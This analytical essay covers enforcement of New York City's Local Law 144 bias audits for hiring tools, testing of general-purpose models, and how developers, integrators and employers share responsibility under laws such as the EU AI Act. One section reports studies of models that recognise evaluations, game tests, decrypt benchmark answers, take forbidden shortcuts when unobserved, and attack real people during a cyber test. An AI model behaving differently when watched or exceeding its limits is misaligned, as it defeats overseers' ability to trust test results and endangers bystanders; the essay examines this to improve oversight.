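However lawmakers divide the duties, companies have to carry them out, and somebody has to notice when they don't. The best evidence on whether this happens comes from New York City, which has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law requires employers to publish yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. These audits cover far less than a full impact assessment, because the auditor only has to compare how often a tool favours people from different groups. Checking a few published ratios should be much easier than judging whether a company has thought properly about harm.

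### What Local Law 144 requires of employers

An employer may use an automated tool to screen applicants for jobs in the city only if an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The auditor must not have helped build the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor, but the city does not approve auditors.

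The whole duty falls on the employer. The vendor can arrange the audit but is not responsible for it, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). In the hiring example, neither the integrator nor the model's developer has to do anything.

The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgment. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits this to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of its own staff. An employer whose recruiters give a tool's ranking no more weight than the interview therefore needs no audit.

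For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor first works out the share of each group that the tool selects. The impact ratio is that share divided by the share for the most selected group. The city's rule includes this example:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 797 | 412 | 52% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 408 | 204 | 50% | 0.97 |
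| Black or African American | 390 | 170 | 44% | 0.84 |

The auditor repeats the calculation for men and women, and for each combination of sex and race. Under a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a process may be discriminatory. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

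The ratio is an imprecise test for the name effect. If the hiring assistant puts forward 50% of White applicants and 48% of equally qualified Black applicants, the ratio is 0.96, which would worry few people. If it puts forward 10% and 8%, the gap is still two percentage points, but the ratio is 0.80. Real applicants also differ in experience and training, so the ratio cannot show whether their names caused the gap. A correspondence audit of matched applications can show this, but the city does not require one.

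For a tool that scores applicants, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss bias at the top of the list. Suppose 100 Black and 100 White applicants compete for ten interviews, and 50 from each group score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00 even if White applicants have the ten highest scores.

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, with penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. It deals only with missing audits and notices, and refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights. Applicants cannot sue an employer for failing to publish an audit.

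### Why a missing audit proves nothing

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched for bias audits and notices from 391 employers as a job applicant would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They did this in October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement of the law began. The researchers confirmed 18 audits and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

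These numbers come from the law's first months and an unusual sample. Most of the employers had hired Cornell graduates. The researchers also added employers that their pilot study had identified, which probably raised the share with audits. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that arrived only after someone applied. More audits appeared later, and at least 116 were public by early November 2024.

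Wright and colleagues explain why a rate of 5% doesn't show that employers are widely violating the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, or may give it too little weight for the law to apply. It may never have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have posted the audit where it is hard to find. It may also have paid for an audit and decided not to publish it. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Researchers can therefore count the employers that comply but not those that violate the law.

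Each employer decides whether the law covers it, and outsiders cannot easily challenge the decision. Of 26 employers that replied to the researchers' survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two employers could use the same tool and only one be covered, because coverage depends on how much weight each gives to the tool's output. One employer said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City but still used them elsewhere. That may have protected applicants in the city, but anyone counting audits would see it as a missing audit.

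Lawmakers could avoid much of this uncertainty by requiring every large employer to state publicly whether it uses a covered tool. A false answer would then be a violation that a regulator could prove. The city also has no central register of audits, so applicants have to search each employer's website. The students often gave up after clicking through more than a dozen pages.

### What the published audits show and hide

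Wright and colleagues counted 386 impact ratios in the audits that employers published, and only nine were below 0.8. The tools may mostly be fair by this measure, or employers may have withheld audits with worse results. In a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said that many hiring tools on the market, if not most, fall below 0.8. Several said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Auditors have a commercial reason to exaggerate how common problems are, so their estimate needs some caution, but they have less reason to falsely report that clients broke the law.

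Employers also have a motive to withhold bad results. A fine of $1,500 a day for a single continuing violation adds up to at most $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help applicants bring a much larger discrimination claim. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that removed an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two categories. They could not find out why, and the employer may have stopped using the tool. Still, the published audits probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

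The rules also allow audits that reveal little about the employer that posts them, because several employers can pool their data even if they used the tool for different kinds of jobs. Suppose 100 Black and 100 White people apply for a sales job, and another 100 from each group apply for a warehouse job. The tool selects 40 Black and 60 White applicants for sales, but 60 Black and 40 White applicants for the warehouse. In the pooled data it selects 100 from each group, so the impact ratio is 1.00, although the ratio within each job is only 0.67. The danger seems real, since Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study that found hiring tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

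Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the audits that Wright and colleagues analysed, employers omitted 20% of the impact ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) want the city to abolish this exception because it hides the people the law should protect.

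Their argument has merit, but ratios for very small groups are unreliable. In another part of the city's example, the tool selects seven of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Collecting more data on small groups would help more than publishing such figures without a warning.

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who run a company that sells auditing software, point out that auditors usually have to trust the data their clients provide. They suspect that some published audits used data from outside New York, because the mix of applicants did not look like the city's. They propose that regulators pick a small share of audited tools at random and run each one to verify the data. This would cost much less than inspecting every tool, and every employer would still face some chance of an inspection.

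The rule also requires a new audit every year but does not mention changes to the tool. An employer could rely for 11 months on audit results for a language model that the integrator had already replaced.

### How the city checked

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits government agencies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The city department responsible for enforcement had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

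Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the 32 companies came from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, which had identified them because they had published audits. The department was therefore checking the employers that had made the most visible effort to comply, rather than typical ones. The possible violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. Nobody has established that all 17 broke the law, but the difference suggests that the department's review was superficial. For these reviews, the department did not use the formal workbook it had written for such investigations or ask for the help available from the city's technology office.

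The department otherwise waited for complaints, and few arrived. The auditors made test calls to 311, the city's complaint line, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Most of the test calls did not appear in the city's records as complaints about hiring tools.

Complaints would be a poor way to enforce this law even if the telephone line worked perfectly. When an employer posts neither an audit nor a notice, its applicants probably don't know that a tool ranked them, so the employers that disclose the least are also the least likely to attract complaints.

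Wright and colleagues say the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the auditors concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely attempted it. The department blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints, so lack of money seems to have mattered more than lack of legal power.

Six months before the audit appeared, the head of the department had given the city council a similar explanation. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (Mayuga, 2025), she said that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, and that the previous administration had provided no new resources for the law. She also said that the department had received few complaints and would continue its "education-first approach". An agency that enforces an audit law needs staff who can interpret the audits.

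### What the city has done since

The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, staff training, better records, stronger reviews of published audits and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. But it refused to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, to study why complaints were so rare, or to investigate all the potential violations the auditors had found. It said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which is a weak argument given how little it had looked for violations.

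According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the city's department has since become more aggressive under its new head, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has increased its budget and staff, and it now has a research and analytics division for complex investigations. According to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026), Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, which could include Local Law 144.

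This removes part of the excuse the department gave in 2025. The department may still not examine bias audits, because it also has to deal with hidden fees, subscription cancellations and personalised pricing. WilmerHale nevertheless advises companies to list the automated employment tools they use, which suggests that employers' lawyers now take the risk of an investigation more seriously.

### Assessments that stay inside the company

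New York does require employers to publish their results, but rules on the most serious risks of general-purpose AI often let assessors keep theirs private. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers laws, guidance, strategies and bills from the European Union and 19 countries or territories, including Japan, Brazil, South Korea and the United Kingdom. It excludes the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models.

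Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had at least one provision on assessing systemic risks. Fewer than a quarter of these provisions required the assessor to share the result with a named authority, 65% expressly did not, and the rest did not address the question. When a company assesses itself under a provision that doesn't require sharing, its findings may never reach a regulator that could act on them.

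Public authorities carry out the assessment under 46% of the provisions, so a duty to send it to an authority would often add little. Many of the provisions are also voluntary guidance or bills that may never pass. Schwab and colleagues studied what the texts require and did not observe what companies or regulators do. They also looked only at large-scale risks, so their results don't cover ordinary rules on hiring tools.

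Checks by outsiders are uncommon too. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on testing models or verifying claims about them. Ninety allowed or required companies and agencies to assess themselves, while only 30 provided for assessment by an independent third party, and some did both. Most provisions that named a safety test did not specify what counted as passing it.

Several countries have created public institutes with the expertise to test models, but most of these institutes cannot make a developer fix what they find. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, for example, tests models that companies choose to submit and cannot order changes, though a developer may still fix a fault because the institute's experts have explained it well. The European AI Office is the only evaluation body in the sample that can act on its own findings.

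A regulator that receives every assessment can compare them, notice who has filed nothing and choose which companies to inspect. But receiving them would not solve the problem by itself. In New York, the department could read the published audits online and still missed most of the potential violations.

### Governments as deployers

Public bodies also buy AI tools, and a government should find it easier to enforce rules on its own agencies than on thousands of private employers. Schwab and colleagues describe several attempts to do this. New South Wales in Australia requires its agencies to use an AI assessment framework that covers, among other things, whether they can shut a system down. A Brazilian rule requires audits of the impact assessments for AI used in courts.

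Japan's 2026 guideline on buying generative AI requires a check before release and another after a major model update. A similar rule in New York would cover cases in which an integrator replaces the model soon after a bias audit. But the Japanese guideline binds only suppliers to the government, so private employers in Japan benefit only if their suppliers use the same checks for all customers.

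New York City's experience suggests that governments also struggle to keep track of their own systems. In 2026 the State Comptroller published a separate audit of how the city manages its agencies' AI. According to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), one concern was that the city relies on agencies to report their own tools. A year earlier, the Comptroller found that New York State also lacked an effective framework for governing its agencies' use of AI.

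The city replied that its March 2026 annual report listed a record number of algorithmic tools. That could mean that agencies had become more honest, had bought more AI, or both. The list doesn't distinguish an agency that left out a tool from one that has none, just as the lack of a published audit doesn't show whether a private employer is breaking Local Law 144. The city could look for missing tools by comparing the list with its purchasing records, though those might also omit free chatbots and features that vendors add to existing software.

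## Whether a general-purpose model can be assessed before its uses are known

New York's auditors can calculate an impact ratio because a hiring tool does one job and they know what counts as being selected. The developer of a general-purpose model has no comparable outcome to count before release, when customers have not yet decided what to do with it. Wang and colleagues think this undermines the assumption behind many audit and assessment laws that a developer can meaningfully test a system before anyone uses it.

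### Why a single-task system is easier to test

Suppose a software firm builds an older kind of hiring tool, one that predicts whether an applicant would stay in the job for a year. The firm has files on 10,000 past employees and knows who stayed. It trains the tool on 8,000 of these files, then runs it on the other 2,000 and compares the predictions with what happened. If 1,600 predictions are right, the tool is 80% accurate. The firm can repeat the calculation separately for men and women.

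Wang and colleagues attribute the strength of such tests to three properties. The test has an obvious target, because the firm trained the tool to do one thing. It can have the right scope, because the tool receives only applicants' files and the tester can cover the kinds it will receive. Other people can also reproduce the result, so a regulator with the same files and the same measure could check the firm's claim.

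The test can still be bad, because how long someone stays in a job is only a stand-in for how well they do it. But an outsider can at least see what the firm chose to predict and object to it.

### What changes with a general-purpose model

A language model learns mainly by predicting missing words in a huge amount of text. A developer could measure how well it predicts text held back from training, but employers don't need to know that. Testers therefore choose something broader, such as reasoning or bias, and write scenarios to represent it, usually as multiple-choice or yes/no questions. According to Wang and colleagues, these questions seldom resemble real tasks, and scores on them are often only weakly related to performance on those tasks.

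The range of inputs is also much harder to cover. In hiring alone, an integrator choosing between five sets of instructions, three scoring formats and two ways of shortening applications could build 30 different assistants on one model. Testing each on 40 kinds of job would take 1,200 tests, and the developer may have hundreds of such customers. Wang and colleagues point out that these choices can make one model behave very differently on what looks like the same task, so results from a few set-ups are weak evidence of how the others will behave.

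The results of bias tests are hard to reproduce because two teams can write different scenarios and reach different conclusions without either making a mistake. One team could repeat the other's test exactly if it had the scenarios and settings, and if the developer still offered that version of the model. This would confirm the result without making it more relevant to hiring.

Wang and colleagues also apply Selbst's older idea of the "framing trap", which means leaving out the people and organisations around a system. They consider it largely unavoidable when someone tests only the model. One of their examples is SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have required developers to assess, before release, whether a model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling critical harm. They object that this ignores how users behave and how companies deploy the model.

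This argument is strongest for unusual uses, and hiring is not unusual. xAI listed résumé screening among the uses of its own model. A developer could test for the twenty most common uses without knowing exactly who its customers will be, but it would miss rare uses and the effects of each integrator's design.

### A general bias test and a hiring decision

A general bias test might describe a man and a woman who both applied for a mechanic's job, and ask which of them knew less about engines. The model can answer "the man", "the woman" or "not enough information", and the tester counts how often it picks the stereotype. The employer's question is quite different:

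| | General bias test | What the employer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Short invented questions | Full applications for its own vacancies |
| Instructions to the model | Written by the tester | Written by the integrator |
| Result | Share of stereotyped answers | Who appears at the top of the ranking |
| Human involvement | None | Recruiters who accept or ignore the ranking |

A model might do well on the test because its developer trained it to answer "not enough information" to questions like this, yet still rate a job application lower because of the applicant's name. Another model might score poorly but do little harm in a hiring assistant that deletes names and never mentions sex.

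The same bias can also do more or less harm depending on how the employer chooses whom to interview. Suppose a model scores applicants out of 100 and takes one point off those with certain names. If the employer interviews everyone who scores above 50, the lost point matters only to the few who would otherwise have scored just above 50. If 300 people compete for ten interviews and the best 40 all score between 88 and 92, one point could decide who gets an interview.

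Even tests of hiring itself can give conflicting results, as they did on names in Gao and colleagues' study and *Can AI Judge You?*. The two studies used different models as well as different tasks, so the task may not explain all of the disagreement. But if one hiring test is an unreliable guide to another, a test about stereotypes is probably a worse guide to hiring, so a good score on it should not reassure an employer much.

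The problem also arises outside hiring. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of speech recognition, which makes more errors with speakers of African American Vernacular English. A test of the model can measure the error rate. But if a court uses the software for its transcripts, the errors may enter the official record and affect a judgment, and a tester would have to study the court to find out whether they did.

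Raman and colleagues add that researchers understand little about how a developer's choices lead to unfair results downstream. They therefore doubt that developers can ensure fairness by selecting better training data or removing every difference between groups. They still want developers to run general tests for bias, both to give customers a rough guide and to give developers a reason to care about the results.

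### Hazards that travel with the model

Some hazards depend much less on who deploys the model. A model that can give a novice real help with a biological weapon may be able to do so through a tutoring app or a customer service chatbot, unless something in the product blocks it. The tester wants to know whether anyone could get this help, so what most customers use the model for matters much less. The UK's AI Security Institute does this kind of work. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it studied more than 30 advanced systems in two years, including their capabilities in cyber security, chemistry and biology.

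Such tests can influence what developers do. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. Tests can confirm that a model is able to give such help more easily than they can rule it out. When a model doesn't give the help, the tester may have asked badly, and a more persistent user might succeed.

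Testing the model also measures only part of the risk, because an attacker still faces the other obstacles in Wang and colleagues' risk chain, such as restricted materials. The risk of cyberattacks is harder to judge from the model alone, because the same skills help defenders find flaws in their own networks. Still, a developer can learn much about these dangers before release, and waiting to see how customers use the model could be disastrous.

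### Models that recognise tests

A test of a model is useful only if the model behaves roughly the same way outside the test. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of US models in just a few months.

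A model that recognises a test can also look more capable than it is. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a test of how well one of the company's Claude models could find obscure information on the web. In some cases the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

In December 2026 AISI published a study of how well people can oversee advanced models, summarised in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening, some faster than expected. The study included a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of runs in one test, the model considered whether it was under evaluation, according to a Chinese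 news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

Given this figure, AISI could not assume the model believed the scenario was real. But the model could consider that it was being tested without concluding that it was, and a result from one test does not mean the model would suspect 96% of all tests.

The 96% figure also lacks a comparison with ordinary use. Suppose a model runs equal numbers of tests and real tasks. If the question of whether it is being tested also came up in 90% of real tasks, only about 52% of the runs where it came up would be tests, so it would be almost useless for telling the two apart. If it came up in 2% of real tasks, about 98% of those runs would be tests. The figure also doesn't show whether the model behaved differently as a result.

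Research on model behaviour has produced mixed findings. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study from OpenAI, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations. The tests examined how agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, respond to things like warnings and restrictions. All six did worse in the tests than in real use, the opposite of what people usually fear. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions.

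A small experiment gives more support to the usual fear that models behave better when they know they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of a task designed to tempt it. The rate fell to 7% when the instructions began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour". The previous version's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The post calls its results very tentative, and they come from one artificial task. They are compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's findings, since the added line gave the model a strong hint about what the test measured.

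Anthropic has looked for the same effect inside Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company's tools linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A regulator reading a developer's risk assessment would need that estimate.

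Models' awareness of being tested may also become harder to detect. Testers often look for it in a model's written reasoning, but 凤凰网 reports that, without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six minutes. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that awareness of tests may be more common than the company believes.

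These doubts apply mostly to good results, and a failure found in an assessment deserves more weight than a pass. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which an earlier Claude model, during one of AISI's cyber tests, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In re-enactments, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model reasoned that the setting was simulated.

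None of these studies tested hiring tools. A model could easily recognise that it is being tested when asked which of two people knew less about engines. A realistic application that arrives through the finished hiring assistant, with the integrator's usual instructions, offers far fewer clues. This is another reason to test the product as well as the model.

### Dividing the tests between developer and deployer

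As a compromise, the developer could test the model's capabilities and publish the results, and the deployer could test the system where it will be used. Raman and colleagues propose a version of this for fairness. Developers would study how their design choices affect fairness. They would also disclose which customers they supply, or at least enough information for outside researchers to do the studies. Deployers would evaluate their own systems and disclose information about their users. Raman and colleagues don't prescribe a particular result, such as a minimum ratio between groups' selection rates, because they think the right one depends on the context.

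They use "deployer" to mean a company that builds a model into an application, which in the hiring example is mainly the integrator. This makes the proposal more realistic than one that required the employer to do all the testing.

The tester would need to run many applications through the same product that recruiters use, with the same instructions and model version, and to know when any of these changes. The integrator can do this. An employer may have only a screen for handling real applicants, and would need the integrator's permission and probably a separate test account to run the test.

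Few employers have enough real applicants to detect a small gap, but a test using matched pairs of fictitious applications needs far fewer. A tester would need only about 1,000 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap like the one Gao and colleagues found in GPT-3.5-turbo. If the bias varies between jobs, the tester would need about 1,000 pairs for each kind of job, which an integrator with many customers could still manage.

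Fictitious applications cannot show what recruiters do with the ranking. To learn this, the employer would have to record whether recruiters read applications near the bottom and how often they depart from the tool's order. Even a small employer could keep such records, though it might have too few vacancies to draw firm conclusions.

The work also takes some skill. Someone has to write believable applications for each job, choose what to measure, and understand that a test with 1,000 pairs can easily miss a smaller gap. A large employer could hire a specialist, but a firm that fills ten posts a year will probably have to rely on the integrator's results. Such a firm should at least ask whether the integrator tested the current version on similar jobs.

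A developer's published results would help most if they included the test questions, the settings, the model version and separate figures for common uses such as hiring. A single bias score might help an integrator choose which models to try first, but the integrator would still have to test its own product. Raman and colleagues accept that gathering information does not guarantee accountability, especially when people have no way to seek redress. A regulator could reduce the cost of testing by supplying a shared set of matched applications, but it would have to keep them secret and replace them regularly to stop developers from training their models to pass.

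## What a deployer can change in a system built on someone else's model

Suppose the integrator runs its 1,000 matched pairs and finds that the hiring assistant scores some applicants lower because of their names. The integrator usually cannot retrain the model, but it controls almost everything else in the system. The employer controls much less, mainly whether and how its recruiters use the ranking.

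### Changes around the model

The integrator can switch to another model. This may be enough to fix the name effect, since Gao and colleagues found no significant gap in some newer models. But a model that treats names evenly may be worse at something else, such as reading foreign qualifications, so the integrator has to repeat its other tests. Switching also doesn't help with a fault that every suitable model shares, and there may be few models to choose from. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, wrote a compliance checklist with staff at the bank Intesa Sanpaolo. They report that firms face market pressure to adopt the latest technology, and that proprietary models still outperform open ones in the benchmark studies they cite.

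Rewriting the instructions is cheaper. The integrator can tell the model to score only the listed requirements and ignore names, but this may not work because the model still reads the names. Small changes of wording can also have unintended effects. *The regulation of fine-tuning* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026) cites a study in which redundant words alone made models' output significantly worse. The integrator can often adjust the "temperature" too, a setting that controls how random the answers are. A lower temperature makes scores more consistent, but a model that tends to take a point off for certain names will also do that more consistently.

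A filter is more reliable for names because it deletes them before the application reaches the model. But a school, a sports club or a language can reveal much the same information, and some of these details matter for the job. Output filters can block text with a recognisable form, such as an identity number or an insult, but they cannot detect that a score of 71 should have been 74.

The integrator can reduce invented facts by supplying documents for the model to draw on, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. A recruiter who asks about the salary for a post then gets an answer based on the employer's pay scales. But the answer can only be as accurate as the documents. Hacker and Holweg give the example of a maintenance assistant that relies on outdated documentation and endangers workers. A test that compared its answers with the documents would not reveal the problem, because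 both would contain the same error.

If the hiring assistant is an agent, the integrator can limit its tools. This is probably the most dependable control on the list, because an agent without access to the email system cannot send rejections, whatever the model does. But an agent can still do damage with the tools it needs for its job. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal in 2025. Claude lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Running the machine requires permission to buy stock and set prices, and an agent with those permissions can do all of this.

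Fine-tuning changes the model itself. The integrator could train it on applications that experts had scored without seeing the names. If the integrator used an employer's past decisions instead, the model might learn the managers' prejudices. Hacker and Holweg also warn that even minimal fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour significantly and unexpectedly, so the integrator has to test for more than the fault it meant to fix.

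The employer can require recruiters to check the output. Recruiters can catch a summary that credits someone with the wrong degree, but they won't notice a few missing points by reading a single application. They may also adopt the tool's bias. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) cites research which found that biased recommendations from language models alter people's own hiring decisions.

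An employer that stops using the tool protects its own applicants from it, but applicants to other employers gain nothing. The recruiters who take over may also be more biased than the tool.

### What stays with the developer

The developer of a commercial model normally keeps the training data and the weights. Even customers who fine-tune a model may never receive the new weights. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes an arrangement in which customers upload their data and pay the developer to fine-tune the model on its own computers. The developer also decides how the model behaves by default and which requests it refuses. Customers can add safeguards, but they usually cannot inspect or remove the built-in ones.

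Developers can control some hazards better than their customers can. Gardhouse and colleagues argue, for example, that a developer can prevent a model from reproducing sensitive training data more reliably than many separate customers can with overlapping safeguards.

The developer may also have logs of use across all its customers. If 200 hiring products each showed a small gap between groups, the integrators might each have too little data to notice it, but the developer might have enough. Contracts and privacy law may prevent the developer from analyzing the logs, and it would still need some way to tell which group each applicant belonged to.

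An integrator that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers keeps the logs, decides when to change versions and can fine-tune the model as it likes. It can also remove safeguards, so the developer loses control that might have protected people. The integrator needs the hardware and skill to run the model, and it can't tell why an applicant got a low score just by having the weights. Punzi and colleagues note that even open-source models are opaque in this way.

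In the table below, removing a harm means correcting its cause rather than blocking individual cases.

| Harm | Who can detect it | Who can reduce it | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased ranking | Integrator or developer, using matched applications; employer only with many applicants | Integrator, by deleting names; employer, by relying less on the ranking | Developer, if the bias is in the model; integrator, if its own design causes it or another model lacks it |
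| Invented facts, such as a degree the applicant never earned | Employer, by comparing the summary with the application | Integrator, by making the model quote the application; employer, by checking | Probably nobody completely, though the developer can make it rarer |
| Leaked data, such as another applicant's address | Integrator, from its logs; developer, by testing for memorised training data | Integrator, by sending less data and filtering the output | Integrator, if its database is at fault; developer, if the model memorised the data |
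| Harmful advice, such as asking applicants about pregnancy | Recruiters who see the advice; integrator and developer, through tests | Integrator, through instructions and filters; employer, by training recruiters | Developer, at least in part |
| Agent acting beyond its instructions, such as rejecting people without approval | Integrator, from records of the agent's actions; employer, from complaints | Integrator, by requiring approval; employer, by limiting the accounts the agent can use | Integrator, for a given action, by removing the tool; developer, for the general tendency |

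The employer can detect or reduce most of these harms but can rarely remove the cause of one.

### Tracing a bias to one company

Gardhouse and colleagues call this a "many-hands problem", in which several companies share control and knowledge but none sees the whole risk. They warn that risk management suffers when the law separates responsibility from practical control, and cite US experience of software companies shifting risks to their users. They think the EU's AI Act assumes that companies can manage risks using assurances from their suppliers. A company responsible for an agent also needs technical means to monitor it and override its actions.

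Some of the companies involved have no role under the Act. A hiring agent might use a calendar service to arrange interviews and a separate search tool to look up applicants. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the makers of such tools often don't count as providers of a model or an AI system, so the Act relies mainly on contracts to get information from them. Making the model's developer responsible for everything would not work, because it cannot fully anticipate risks that arise from a particular combination of tools and permissions.

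Sharma and Molamohammadi apply similar reasoning to hiring. They reviewed literature from three research databases and examined three laws: the EU's AI Act, New York City's Local Law 144 and Colorado's 2024 act, since repealed. They did not test any hiring tools. They identify four problems:

- A bias may appear only when components work together, so tests of each component miss it.
- Once someone finds a bias, nobody may be able to tell which component or decision caused it.
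- The company with the legal duty to fix it may not be the one with the technical ability.
- No single company may have enough information and control to ensure that the whole system is fair.

They illustrate these with a fictional employer that licenses a screening platform. Eighteen months into the contract, the vendor buys the company that made the platform's matching model, and the version in use no longer matches the original fairness documentation. A recruiter notices that the tool is rejecting too many applicants from certain groups. The vendor blames the employer's cut-off score, and the employer blames the model. Nobody can tell whether the problem began before the takeover, and each company has met its own legal obligations.

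Two companies' products can cause harm in combination. Suppose one company's software extracts dates from applications and misses those in a foreign format, which affects 30 of 100 applicants who trained abroad. Another company's model treats missing dates as a lack of experience and wrongly rejects all 30. Either better extraction software or a model that ignored missing dates would prevent the rejections, so each company could truthfully say that its product works well when combined with a better one.

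The companies could find this out by running the same applications through all four combinations of old and new components. Hacker and Holweg recommend a related test, in which the integrator keeps a copy of the original model and checks whether a harmful output also occurs without the later changes. If it does not, the integrator's changes are the likely cause. Such tests can show which changes would prevent the harm, but if either of two changes would prevent it, the law or a contract still has to settle who should pay.

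Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that no single company can see enough to audit the whole system, even if all the companies cooperate. This seems too strong, because cooperating companies could give one auditor access to everything. Sharma and Molamohammadi also recommend such audits, including tests of components separately and together. Trade secrets and the lack of a duty to cooperate look like bigger obstacles than the number of companies. The study gives good reasons to expect companies to struggle to trace a bias, but it does not measure how often they fail. The researchers also say they have not tested their recommendations in practice.

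### When a change makes a firm the legal provider

Under EU law, the integrator is already the provider of the hiring assistant. If it modifies the model enough, it also becomes the provider of a general-purpose model and takes on some of a developer's duties.

The AI Act does not specify how much modification is enough. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret it as a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The main indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If a firm cannot find out or estimate that amount, the threshold is a third of 10^25 calculations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement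 on them.

Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below this threshold. Suppose an integrator trains a model on 50,000 applications of 1,000 words each, three times over, for a total of 150 million words. If the developer originally trained the model on 15 trillion words, a third of that would be 5 trillion, more than 33,000 times the integrator's total. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently qualify and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

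A firm that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and summary of training data have to cover only the data it added. But if the original model carried systemic risk, the firm must also notify the Commission and evaluate and mitigate the modified model's systemic risks.

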